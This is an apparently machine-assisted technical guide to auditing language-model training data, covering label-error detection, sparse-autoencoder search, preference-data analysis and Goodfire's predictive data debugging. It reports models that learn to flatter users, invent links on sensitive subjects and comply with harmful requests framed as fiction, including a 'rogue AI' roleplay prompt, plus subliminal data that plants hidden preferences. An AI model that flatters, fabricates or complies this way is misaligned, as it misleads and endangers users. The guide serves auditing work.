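The SAE may be particularly weak at finding harmful text. The researchers found labels for only 61,521 of the main SAE's 65,536 features, and suggest this may be because Goodfire had removed "a significant portion of harmful features". In searches of 10,000 texts from the Pile, the SAE did much worse on two queries for harmful text than ordinary embeddings used with example phrases from a language model. Its average precision, which is 1 when every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one, was 0.06 for sexually explicit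 text, compared with 0.44 for the embeddings, and 0.18 for hostile language, compared with 0.46.

The removals may not be the reason, because a feature labelled as sexually explicit narrative was still available and the SAE did just as badly on programming questions. These were its three worst results on the Pile, and its overall results matched or beat those of the alternatives on most of the collections tested. But an auditor who gets few hits for abuse shouldn't conclude that the data contains little of it.

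Labels can also be wrong, since each one is guessed from a few snippets. A broad feature sometimes stays inactive when a more specific one covers the same case, so counting the texts where the broad feature is active can give too low a total. Removing the topic doesn't guarantee useful groups either. Neither SAEs nor ordinary embeddings could sort a set of tweets by sentiment or emotion.

A set of 61,521 features has about 1.9 billion possible pairs. If chance alone produced a striking score for one pair in a million, the auditor would have about 1,900 false leads. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that the usual ways of checking features don't control the share of false discoveries.

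The tests were also small, with texts under 2,048 tokens and collections of at most 10,000 texts. Getting features from layer 50 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B takes about 88 billion operations per token, while training a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 192 billion. Processing all of OLMo's pretraining corpus would therefore take nearly half as much computation as pretraining the model. OLMo's post-training data is a much more realistic target because it has about 2,900 times fewer tokens.

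### What the auditor still has to read

An auditor should read random samples of both labelled and unlabelled texts. Suppose a program labels 4,000 of 100,000 replies as dismissive. The auditor reads 100 of these and agrees with 60 of the labels, which suggests about 2,400 dismissive replies. The auditor then reads 100 of the other 96,000 and finds two that are dismissive. That suggests another 1,920, so the label would have caught only 56% of the dismissive replies. Because the second estimate is based on only two replies, the true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 91%, so the auditor should read more unlabelled replies next.

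The auditor also has to work out what a pattern means. In 5,000 online comments, Jiang and colleagues found that features for offensive language occurred together with features for race, gender and religion. The commenters could have been abusing these groups or objecting to abuse, and a model would learn different things from each. In the Pile, a link between questions and software came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and needed no correction.

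Sometimes the texts don't show what a developer intended. Jiang and colleagues checked how Ai2 had produced the maths answers for Tulu 3, and found that Ai2 had told the model writing them to include "I hope it is correct". They couldn't tell whether Ai2 had meant Tulu 3 to learn the phrase.

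## Finding mislabelled examples

Many datasets have labels that a model or filter will learn from, such as whether a text is toxic or safe, or which of two answers is better. Checking every label means rereading every example, so most tools rank the examples by how suspicious their labels look, and a person then judges those at the top.

### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

A label is wrong if a careful reader who knows the subject and applies the dataset's own definition would reject it. For example, "Thanks, that fixed it" is wrongly labelled if it is marked as toxic, probably because someone pressed the wrong key. But two people can understand both the comment "This code is garbage" and the definition of toxicity and still disagree about the label. An auditor who changes that label replaces one opinion with another, and the model is trained as if the question had a settled answer.

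Annotators often disagree about labels for harm and values. *BeaverTails* is a set of question-and-answer pairs for safety training, and its annotators agreed on only 81.68% of safety labels, according to *CourtGuard* (2026). Some apparent errors come from differing definitions. BeaverTails labels the pair as a whole, so a harmful question followed by a refusal can count as safe, while many moderation datasets would mark the question itself as unsafe. In the part of BeaverTails that *CourtGuard* examined, mismatches like this explained most of the labels that changed. An auditor should therefore find out what a label describes before looking for mistakes.

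### How confident learning works

The best-known method for ranking suspicious labels comes from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. It needs only the existing labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities, and it has four steps:

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a classifier on three of them, use it to predict labels for the fourth, and rotate until every text has a held-out prediction. A classifier that had trained on a text might simply repeat the label it had memorised.
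2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold *tⱼ* is the average probability of class *j* among the texts that carry label *j*.
3. Give each text a likely label, which is the class whose probability reaches its threshold (the most probable one, if several do). Leave out texts that reach no threshold. Then count the texts in a table of given against likely labels.
4. Rank the texts by margin, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. The lowest margins go to a reviewer first.

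Six invented comments show how this works:

| Text | Given label | P(toxic) | P(safe) | Likely label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You people are vermin" | Toxic | 0.95 | 0.05 | Toxic | 0.90 |
| "Nobody wants your kind here" | Toxic | 0.90 | 0.10 | Toxic | 0.80 |
| "Thanks, that fixed it" | Toxic | 0.10 | 0.90 | Safe | −0.80 |
| "The museum opens at ten" | Safe | 0.05 | 0.95 | Safe | 0.90 |
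| "Go back where you came from" | Safe | 0.85 | 0.15 | Toxic | −0.70 |
| "This code is garbage" | Safe | 0.60 | 0.40 | None | −0.20 |

The toxic threshold is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.65, and the safe threshold is (0.95 + 0.15 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.50. "This code is garbage" reaches neither, so the program doesn't count it, although a simpler rule that trusted the more probable class would have called its label wrong. The other five texts give this table:

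| | Likely toxic | Likely safe |
|---|---|---|
| Given toxic | 2 | 1 |
| Given safe | 1 | 1 |

The reviewer would read "Thanks, that fixed it" first, then "Go back where you came from". The program can also estimate the total number of errors by scaling each row to sum to the number of texts with that label. The safe row becomes 1.5 and 1.5, so the estimate is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 errors in six texts. This estimate is crude with so few texts but more useful with thousands.

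Using a separate threshold for each class helps when a classifier consistently gives one class higher probabilities. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the probabilities are good enough and the chance of an error depends only on a text's true class. For toxicity, the second condition would mean that annotators miss open threats as often as coded insults, which is unlikely.

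### What people found when they checked the flags

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied the method to ten well-known test sets of images, text and audio. Five paid workers reviewed each flagged example, and the researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, the reviews confirmed 51% of the flags. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets.

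The results for the three text datasets show how much of this was disagreement:

| Test set | Flags checked | Workers upheld the label | Workers agreed on the suggested label | No clear replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (forum posts by topic) | 93 | 11 | 22 | 60 |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 1,310 | 585 | 173 | 552 |
| Amazon Reviews (star ratings) | 1,000 | 268 | 302 | 430 |

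For IMDB, 55% of the flags count as confirmed errors. These are made up of the 13% of flags where a majority backed the suggested label and the 42% where no answer got three votes. A program that switched every flagged label would have made many changes that the workers didn't support.

Northcutt and colleagues also had experts review labels that confident learning had not flagged, which few studies do. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the experts rejected 41.4% of the flagged labels they reviewed and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. Because the method had flagged only 11% of the images, these rates imply that it caught roughly a quarter of the errors. More than half of the errors it missed were in photographs that showed both of the objects the experts were asked to choose between, so those labels were more incomplete than false. Confident learning is a good way to decide which examples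 to read first, but finding few flagged labels is poor evidence that a dataset is clean.

### Watching which examples a model struggles to learn

Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, introduced, uses the course of training instead of held-out predictions. Training usually passes over the data several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After each of *E* epochs, a program records the probability *pₑ* that the model gives to the example's existing label. It then calculates

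confidence *μ* = (1/*E*) Σ *pₑ* and variability *σ* = √((1/*E*) Σ (*pₑ* − *μ*)²).

Each example becomes a point on a chart, with variability along the bottom and confidence up the side. The position reflects how the model learned the example, whereas on the earlier maps it reflected what the text was about. Three invented examples would land in different regions:

| Probability of the given label over five epochs | Confidence | Variability | Region |
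|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| 0.20, 0.90, 0.30, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.27 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

Mislabelled examples tend to fall in the hard-to-learn region, because the model keeps predicting a different label. To test this, Swayamdipta and colleagues switched 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of 40,000 fill-in-the-blank puzzles, and retrained the model. Its confidence in the labels of the switched examples fell. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise wrong labels from confidence alone and ran it on the original data. They ran a similar experiment on SNLI, a set of about 500,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence supports the second.

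| | WinoGrande | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Examples flagged | 31 | About 15,000 |
| Wrong or ambiguous among flagged examples checked | 67% | 76% |
| Wrong or ambiguous among unflagged examples checked | 13% | 4% |

In a set as large as SNLI, even the 4% would amount to about 19,000 bad examples, more than the roughly 11,000 among the flagged ones. But the 4% comes from around two examples in a sample of 50, so the true number could be several times higher or lower.

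An auditor shouldn't delete the whole hard-to-learn region, because some of its examples are valuable. In SNLI, low model confidence often coincided with disagreement between annotators, so the region contains texts that people find difficult as well as mislabelled ones. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the hardest third of WinoGrande, it scored 87.2% on a separate set of puzzles, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on everything.

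### Correcting labels with an interactive tool

A ranked list shows suspicious texts one at a time, while an interactive tool can show that many of them involve the same two labels. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes SemLa, a tool for datasets with many similar labels, such as a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 types.

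SemLa places texts on a map according to a classifier's embeddings. A table beside the map lists the labels the classifier confuses, and the user can sort it by frequency. A user who saw that the classifier often confused "harassment" with "criticism" could find those texts on the map, read them in a list, and see which words linked each one to either label. The user could then decide whether to change individual labels or rewrite a definition that annotators had understood in two ways.

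Six language-processing experts, including one who researched abusive language, took part in the year-long study to design SemLa. Battogtokh and colleagues interviewed three of them about an early version, then improved the tool and evaluated it again with expert feedback and case studies. They conclude that SemLa is useful for debugging classifiers and annotating data. This is good evidence that the tool suits how such experts work, but interviews can't measure what share of wrong labels they would find with it. SemLa is also less useful when there are only two labels, because only one pair can be confused.

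### Using language models to check labels

A language model can check labels without being trained on the dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked four models whether a text, such as a summary, agreed with its source. They gave each model four prompts and averaged the answers. Where the models' combined answer differed from the existing label, two experts judged the text without seeing the label or the models' answer.

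When the models disagreed with the existing label, the label was wrong in between 28% and 62% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the models put more than 95% probability on their answer, they were right over two thirds of the time. Nahum and colleagues couldn't measure recall, because the experts didn't review texts where the models agreed with the label.

A study of toxicity labels does allow an estimate of recall. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, used Ministral, a small language model, to label discussions between programmers and score each one from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, such as escalation and subtle criticism. They trained a separate program on 898 discussions that people had labelled, to predict from the scores where Ministral was likely to be wrong. People then reviewed those cases.

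| | Test on labelled discussions | Use on new discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Discussions | 898 | 124,757 |
| Wrong labels from Ministral | 78 (8.7%) | About 298 (0.24%) |
| Flagged for review | 80 | 1,874 |
| Precision | 67.5% | 9% |
| Recall | 69.2% | About 57% |

Precision fell so far largely because wrong labels were much rarer in the new data. The review was still worthwhile, since it took only about 16 hours and led to 169 corrections, 155 of them from safe to toxic. To estimate what the program had missed, two of the researchers checked 5,000 unflagged discussions and found 11 errors, which implies about 129 missed errors in all. The recall figure is uncertain because it depends on so few errors. The reviewers of the flagged discussions also saw Ministral's answer and explanation, which may have swayed them.

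Rahman and colleagues also had a second language model, Qwen, label the discussions, and flagged those where it disagreed with Ministral. This did worse than picking discussions at random. The models disagreed on 87 of the 898 discussions, and Ministral was wrong in only four of those. Since there were only two possible labels, Qwen must have repeated the other 74 of Ministral's 78 mistakes, which made it a weak check.

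Other studies measure something different, which is how often a model agrees with existing labels. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that a language model disagreed with the human labels on 1,066 of 7,838 texts, and it labelled 748 of these as hate speech when people had not. Measured against the human labels, the model's precision at recognising hate speech was 82% and its recall was 92%. These figures don't show how many of the human labels were wrong, but an auditor reading one text a minute could check all 1,066 disagreements in about 18 hours.

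### When the errors follow a pattern

These methods work well for occasional labelling mistakes, because a classifier can learn the right pattern from the many correct labels. But they can miss a mistake that annotators make every time, as could the model that helped engineers recheck road scans.

Suppose the annotation guidelines mentioned only slurs and threats, so annotators marked 400 variants of "Go back where you came from" as safe. A classifier trained on three quarters of the data would learn from about 300 of them, and might give the rest a 97% probability of being safe. Their margin would be 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, which would put them at the bottom of the ranked list and among the easy examples on a cartography chart. Neither tool would point the auditor to the error, and the classifier would have learned to label the phrase safe.

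Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image models on the ImageNet examples whose labels people had corrected. NASNet, a large model, ranked first when scored against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned the annotators' habits, so a more powerful classifier won't necessarily find more errors.

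Safety data can have the same problem. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Nano agreed with 93.0% of the labels it checked in WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and responses. When people relabelled prompts from the same collection for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they agreed with only 72.5% of the original labels. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-5-Nano judged prompts together with their responses. People changed the label from safe to harmful on 18.7% of the prompts written to disguise a harmful request, compared with 7.0% of ordinary prompts. *Paved with True Intents* suggests that the disguises fool automated labellers more than people.

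Labels from language models can also make a classifier's mistakes harder to spot. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers for hate speech on TikTok. When the classifiers were trained on human labels, 2–14% of their errors had confidence above 0.90. The share was 11–30% with labels from a GPT model and 21–39% with labels from a Qwen model. A reviewer who read only the uncertain cases would miss more of the errors from classifiers trained on the models' labels.

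To find a consistent mistake, the auditor needs judgments from outside the process that produced the labels. The auditor can draw random examples, including ones that no tool flagged, and have new readers label them without seeing the existing labels. A sample of about 300 usually includes at least one case of a mistake that affects 1% of the dataset. Some readers should come from the groups that the comments target, since they may recognise a coded insult that others miss. This check won't find poisoned examples with correct labels, and finding preferences that annotators share, such as a liking for long answers, requires a different kind of comparison.

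The readers also shouldn't rely only on the original guidelines. If those guidelines list nothing but slurs and threats, a new reader who follows them will mark "Go back where you came from" as safe too.

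## Reading preference data for what it will teach

New readers can catch wrong labels, but preference data can cause harm even if every label is defensible. Suppose a user shares a short story and asks for comments. One answer praises it and suggests a small change, and the other lists five weaknesses. A reader could reasonably prefer either. But if annotators favour the warmer answer across thousands of such pairs, a model trained on them may learn to flatter people. The auditor has to look for traits that the preferred answers share and the rejected ones lack.

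### A slight lean towards agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence of such a pattern. Sycophancy means seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with their mistakes. The researchers studied HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression predicted the annotators' choices from these comparisons. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors. Annotators were also more likely to choose the more truthful answer.

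No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6%. If agreeing answers win 56 out of 100 otherwise similar pairs, an auditor needs about 280 such pairs to distinguish that rate from an even split.

Training can turn that slight lean into a strong habit. In the DPO formula, let *a* now stand for the agreeing answer and *b* for the other one. If agreeing answers win 56% of the time, the total loss is lowest when σ(β(*a* − *b*)) = 0.56, which makes β(*a* − *b*) = ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. With β at 0.1, *a* − *b* is 2.4, so the odds of the agreeing answer over the other rise about 11-fold. A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would then agree 83% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this minimum, and real answers differ in many ways at once, so the calculation shows what is possible rather than predicting any particular model's behaviour.

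*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same problem for models trained with a separate reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises this line of work as showing that whether training increases or reduces agreement with the user depends on the starting model's own answers. To a first approximation, agreement increases if the answers that endorse the user's belief earn higher rewards on average than those that don't.

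The evidence from real training is more mixed. When Sharma and colleagues selected more strongly for answers that the preference model behind Claude 2 scored highly, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Their study of HH-RLHF also depended on people choosing the 23 features in advance, so it could find a preference for agreement only because somebody already suspected one.

### Reading 4,200 conversations

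Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited HH-RLHF mainly by reading it. They focused on the harmlessness part, for which paid workers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model and marked the more harmful answer in each pair. Anthropic deliberately gave the workers no definition of harm. The researchers read 400 conversations to draw up three categories, then labelled a random sample of 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred conversations.

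| What the preferred answer does | Share |
|---|---|
| Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the request is harmful | 11.8% |
| Fails to answer, for example with nonsense or by repeating the question | 44.5% |
| Gives a harmful answer, though less harmful than the alternative | 43.7% |

Each choice makes sense, since a confused reply is better than instructions for a burglary. But a model trained on these pairs learns from many more examples of confusion than of sensible refusal. To see the effect, the researchers trained three small, older models with DPO (β = 0.1). After training on all of HH-RLHF, GPT-2 Large used "sorry" in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% after training on only the helpfulness part. Some of these outputs were apologies for not understanding the question.

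The same model refused 61% of unsafe prompts, but also 34% of safe ones. A program counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the 61% may partly reflect confusion and overstate how much safer the model became.

Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. This may be because terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness part of the data, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpfulness part. When the researchers removed every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, GPT-2 Large's refusal rate on safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%, but the rate for another model, Pythia, barely changed.

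Reading was essential for the first finding, because someone had to notice that "less harmful" often meant "useless". But the researchers read more than this required, since a sample of 420 conversations would have estimated the share of acceptable answers to within about three percentage points. Only one person labelled each conversation, but disagreement between readers would have to be enormous to turn 12% into a majority. The second finding needed word counts and trained models, because nobody could have seen the uneven pattern by reading a single refusal.

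### Letting the data suggest the features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, describe a way to find such patterns without a list of suspicions. It has three steps:

1. Compute an embedding for each of the two answers, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value that answer B does.
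2. Show GPT-5 five pairs with large values for a feature and ask what distinguishes the answers. Then have a smaller model judge which answer fits that description better in 300 other pairs. Keep the description only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values.
3. Fit a regression to find out whether the feature predicts which answer people preferred.

The regression is

P(A preferred) = σ(*c* + *wz* + *vℓ*),

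where *z* is the feature's value, *ℓ* is the difference in length between the answers, and the program fits *c*, *w* and *v* to the data. Including length matters because annotators often like longer answers, which could make anything common in long answers look popular. Both *z* and *ℓ* are in standard deviations, so an increase of one standard deviation in *z* multiplies the odds that A wins by exp(*w*). In one dataset, the feature for writing in paragraphs instead of a list had a *w* of −0.37, which multiplies the odds by 0.69.

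On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed the check in the second step. About five passed when the same procedure used PCA instead of the autoencoder.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows some of their findings from five of them. The other two were PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tulu 3. Among the five in the table, LMArena collects votes from people comparing chatbots, PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about values, and the Reddit data uses upvotes as preferences.

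| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate, in percentage points | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
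| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 | 10% |

Automated analysis showed a 31-point penalty for refusing, but that number alone doesn't show whether the voters were wrong. They might have been penalizing needless refusals, such as a chatbot declining to discuss kitchen knives. When the researchers read pairs with large values for the feature, they found correct refusals of toxic requests that often lost to unsafe answers. HH-RLHF's annotators had the opposite preference, so a developer who mixes the two datasets may train a model on contradictory preferences.

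Reading the examples also suggested that annotators' response to sustainability reflected its irrelevance to what the users had asked. This is a simpler explanation than the apparent hostility to environmentalism, which would be surprising given that 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A model could still learn to avoid the subject where it is relevant.

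### How much the features explain

The features capture much, but not all, of what makes people prefer an answer. Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on the full text of the same data. The features averaged 0.672 at predicting preferences and the reward model averaged 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged across datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so most of what drove choices in HH-RLHF remained unexplained.

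Three machine learning researchers from outside the project then rated 47 features that predicted preferences. By majority, they found all 47 descriptions clear and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer. The project's researchers call this a basic "sniff test". It checks whether the descriptions make sense to an expert, but doesn't measure how many harmful preferences an expert would find with the method.

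Inverse Constitutional AI, another automated method, uses a language model to propose principles that explain individual choices, then groups and ranks them. Its top ten principles for LMArena did not include the preference for unsafe answers. They tended to be broad, such as answering with creativity and clarity, so an auditor who read only those would have found little to worry about.

To repair the data, Movva and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained new reward models. Accuracy on the safety questions of a standard test, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% with no measurable loss on other questions. The original reward model had apparently learned to favour unsafe answers. The new one was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions, and the experiment didn't test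 a chatbot trained with it.

The method uses the answers without the prompt, so it may confuse refusing a dangerous request with refusing a harmless one. Adding information about how the answers related to the prompt improved predictions only slightly on most datasets, but more on HH-RLHF. Embeddings are also unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, so the pair in which an annotator preferred an adult dose of paracetamol for a toddler would probably look like any other pair about medicines.

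A feature also has to differ within pairs before an auditor can measure a preference for it. If both answers in every customer-service pair give in to the customer, subtracting one from the other removes the feature the auditor is looking for. The auditor then has to study the answers themselves, for example by labelling them by concept.

### Predicting what DPO will strengthen

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) presents a method for forecasting, before DPO training, which behaviours it will strengthen. The main test was on Dolci, the open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Ai2's Olmo 3 models.

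In the accompanying paper, Bhalla and colleagues ran both answers in each pair through the model they planned to train, used an SAE to extract its features, and grouped features that tended to occur together into concepts. They then grouped the pairs by the concepts that appeared in either answer. This grouping ignores which answer won, so the program can then check whether a concept appeared in the winning or the losing answer of each pair.

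In an invented group of pairs about crime stories, a refusal feature is active in 10% of the preferred answers and 60% of the rejected ones, a difference of −50 percentage points. In the rest of the dataset, the figures are 20% and 25%, a difference of −5. The program subtracts the second difference from the first and gets −45, so it predicts that DPO will make the model less likely to refuse when a request involves a crime story. The subtraction is needed because preferred answers may contain more of almost everything, for instance because they are longer. The program also divides the data in half and keeps only results that have the same sign in both halves.

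This gives a view of the whole dataset. A second view starts from groups of similar prompts and shows which concepts separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones in each group. It can reveal a habit that applies only to one kind of request.

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on Dolci and compared its answers before and after DPO. R² was 0.9 for the whole-dataset forecasts and 0.58 for the prompt-specific ones, where 1 means the forecasts account for all the variation and 0 means they do no better than predicting the average. Prompt-specific forecasts are harder because many of the groups contain only about 0.1% of the data.

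An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it measures the overall fit across many concepts. A forecast could score highly by getting the common changes in formatting and tone right, yet miss a rare and dangerous one. The test also used prompts from Dolci itself, so it is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to unfamiliar requests.

People see the results as two linked maps, one of groups of data and one of concepts. Selecting a group brings up a machine-written summary, typical prompts, and the concepts that the preferences most favour or penalise. Goodfire has published an explorer that lets anyone do this for Dolci. It marks each result with a tick or a cross to show whether the two halves of the data agreed.

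### What turned up in Dolci

The most serious finding concerned requests set in fiction. One prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model, as a rogue AI, to find someone selling an illegal substance. The preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, models were more likely to comply with harmful requests, including ones presented as research for a thriller. They also refused fewer harmless requests, so DPO made them more compliant in general.

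A second group of prompts asked for resources on sensitive subjects. After DPO, the model gave many more seemingly helpful links, but the researchers checked them and found that it had invented almost all of them.

The third finding was that ordinary tests of sycophancy showed little change after DPO, but the model had started to praise users who sent it profound-sounding physics questions that made no sense. It had previously answered such questions neutrally.

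The oddest group was fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills nearby fish. The preferred answers describe this in vivid detail while the rejected ones politely decline, and the trained model wrote such stories enthusiastically. The example is mostly silly, but it shows how specific a learned habit can be. If a habit appears in 0.1% of pairs, someone reading at random needs to read about 3,000 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing one example, and one strange story wouldn't suggest a pattern.

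In each of these cases, software first reduced 260,000 pairs to a ranked list of groups and summarized each group. People then browsed the examples, decided which habits were unwelcome and, in the case of the links, discovered why. They had to make these judgments themselves because no program had a rule against, for example, killing fish with bad smells. But the published cases are only the ones researchers noticed, so we can't tell from them how many other unwelcome groups people may have scrolled past.

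### The goblin test

Goodfire also tested the method on a planted habit based on a real case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. One "little goblin" in an answer is harmless, so no single example would have alarmed a reviewer.

Users and employees noticed the habit first. An analysis then traced it to "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all others. OpenAI's staff used the coding agent Codex to compare training outputs that mentioned these creatures with outputs that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style had scored the outputs with creatures higher. The habit had spread to responses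 without the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.5 began training before anyone found the cause.

For the planted version, Bhalla and colleagues added mentions of goblins to 5% of the prompts' answers in both the example answers and the preference data. The model then brought up goblins in about half of its responses on standard tests. Several training adjustments greatly reduced the habit.

The experiment in the paper starts with a detector built from separate examples of goblin talk, so it is good evidence that the fixes work on a known habit. It is weaker evidence that someone browsing the maps would discover an unknown habit, although Goodfire says its pipeline identified the goblin talk as well as removing it.

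### What the fixes did not remove

Bhalla and colleagues tried four kinds of fix for the problems they found in Dolci: deleting the relevant data, changing the model's internal activity during training, adding a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour so that the model has less reason to learn it as a general habit, and adjusting the reward. The last method replaces the reward *r* with *r* − *λs*, where *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. A negative *λ* encourages a concept instead.

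| Behaviour after DPO | Result of the best fix |
|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | More refusals of harmful requests, fairly consistently across four models |
| Inventing links on sensitive subjects | A statistically reliable reduction, but not to the level before DPO |
| Flattering users about nonsense physics | No statistically reliable reduction |
| Writing the unwelcome fan fiction | No statistically reliable reduction |
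| Recognising which benchmark a question came from | No statistically reliable reduction |

The fan fiction persisted after the researchers filtered matching examples out of the preference data. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the example answers used earlier in training. An auditor who checks only the preference data can therefore find a real problem, remove the examples of it, and still end up with a model that has the problem. General sycophancy was also high before DPO, and increasing the penalty on it mostly brought the model back to that level. Very large penalties made the model less accurate on other tasks.

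Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the method into Silico, a platform it sells to model developers, and its post invites readers to sign up. Goodfire argues that its method is better than asking a language model to read the dataset, because the language model has to guess what training will do. That is plausible, but in the tests on film descriptions and chatbot answers described earlier, SAEs were not clearly more accurate than GPT-5 at spotting differences.

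Ai2 (2026) endorsed Goodfire's work in September. It accepts that training on its own data made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, and says developers already knew to test for that problem but not for the fan fiction. Ai2 says Goodfire could change one part of the training process and measure the effect because Ai2 publishes its data, intermediate models and training recipes. Ai2 has its own reasons to promote openness, and it reports Goodfire's results without adding a separate test. But Dolci is public, so sceptics can at least read the preference pairs behind each claim.

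### Predicting an effect that nobody can see in the examples

All of these methods end with a person reading examples, which doesn't help with subliminal learning, because the examples look innocent. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects for fine-tuning data made of example answers instead of preference pairs. People and language models had already screened the data for any mention of its hidden subject, such as pandas.

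The method runs each training example through the untrained model and records the model's internal activity at the last token. It averages these records into a single list of numbers, *h*. It then adds *αh* to the model's internal activity, where *α* sets the strength, while the model answers test questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" If the model starts to favour pandas, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same effect.

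| Answer to a question about favourites | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and GPT-4o detected none of these effects. The new method got the direction right for three and came close on two. It badly underestimated the preference for Reagan, and it predicted a rise for New York when the true rate collapsed. Training on ordinary data without the hidden bias caused a similar collapse, so something else about the training was probably responsible.

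Predictions took about 20% as much GPU time as training and testing the model, so the method is useful as an early warning. But small fine-tuning runs take so little compute that a developer could often train a test model and measure the result directly.

The accuracy in the table may also be higher than an auditor would get. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for *α* and reported the best result, but an auditor wouldn't know the right answer in advance and would have to choose *α* some other way. At high values, the model produced nonsense. Every example in the biased datasets carried the bias, and the researchers left mixtures with normal data for later work. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it to audit most commercial models.

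People still have to choose the questions, because the method can warn about pandas only if someone asks about animals. A warning applies to the whole dataset and doesn't identify which examples to remove.

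## Tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data

Goodfire's predictive data debugging starts with a dataset and forecasts what a model will learn from it. An auditor often has to work from a model's behaviour back to the data behind it. Suppose a tester finds that a finished model encourages people with diabetes to skip their insulin. The tester doesn't know which of three billion documents to read, and perhaps none of the responsible ones mentions insulin.

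### Matching an answer to the training text

The quickest way to get a reading list is Ai2's OLMoTrace. It highlights phrases in an answer that also occur word for word in the training data, and the user can click on one to read the documents that contain it. Liu and colleagues describe five steps:

1. From each token in the answer, the program finds the longest run of tokens that occurs anywhere in the training data. It ignores runs that cross a full stop or line break, begin or end in the middle of a word, or lie inside a longer match.
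2. It keeps the most unusual matches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. To measure how unusual a match is, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens.
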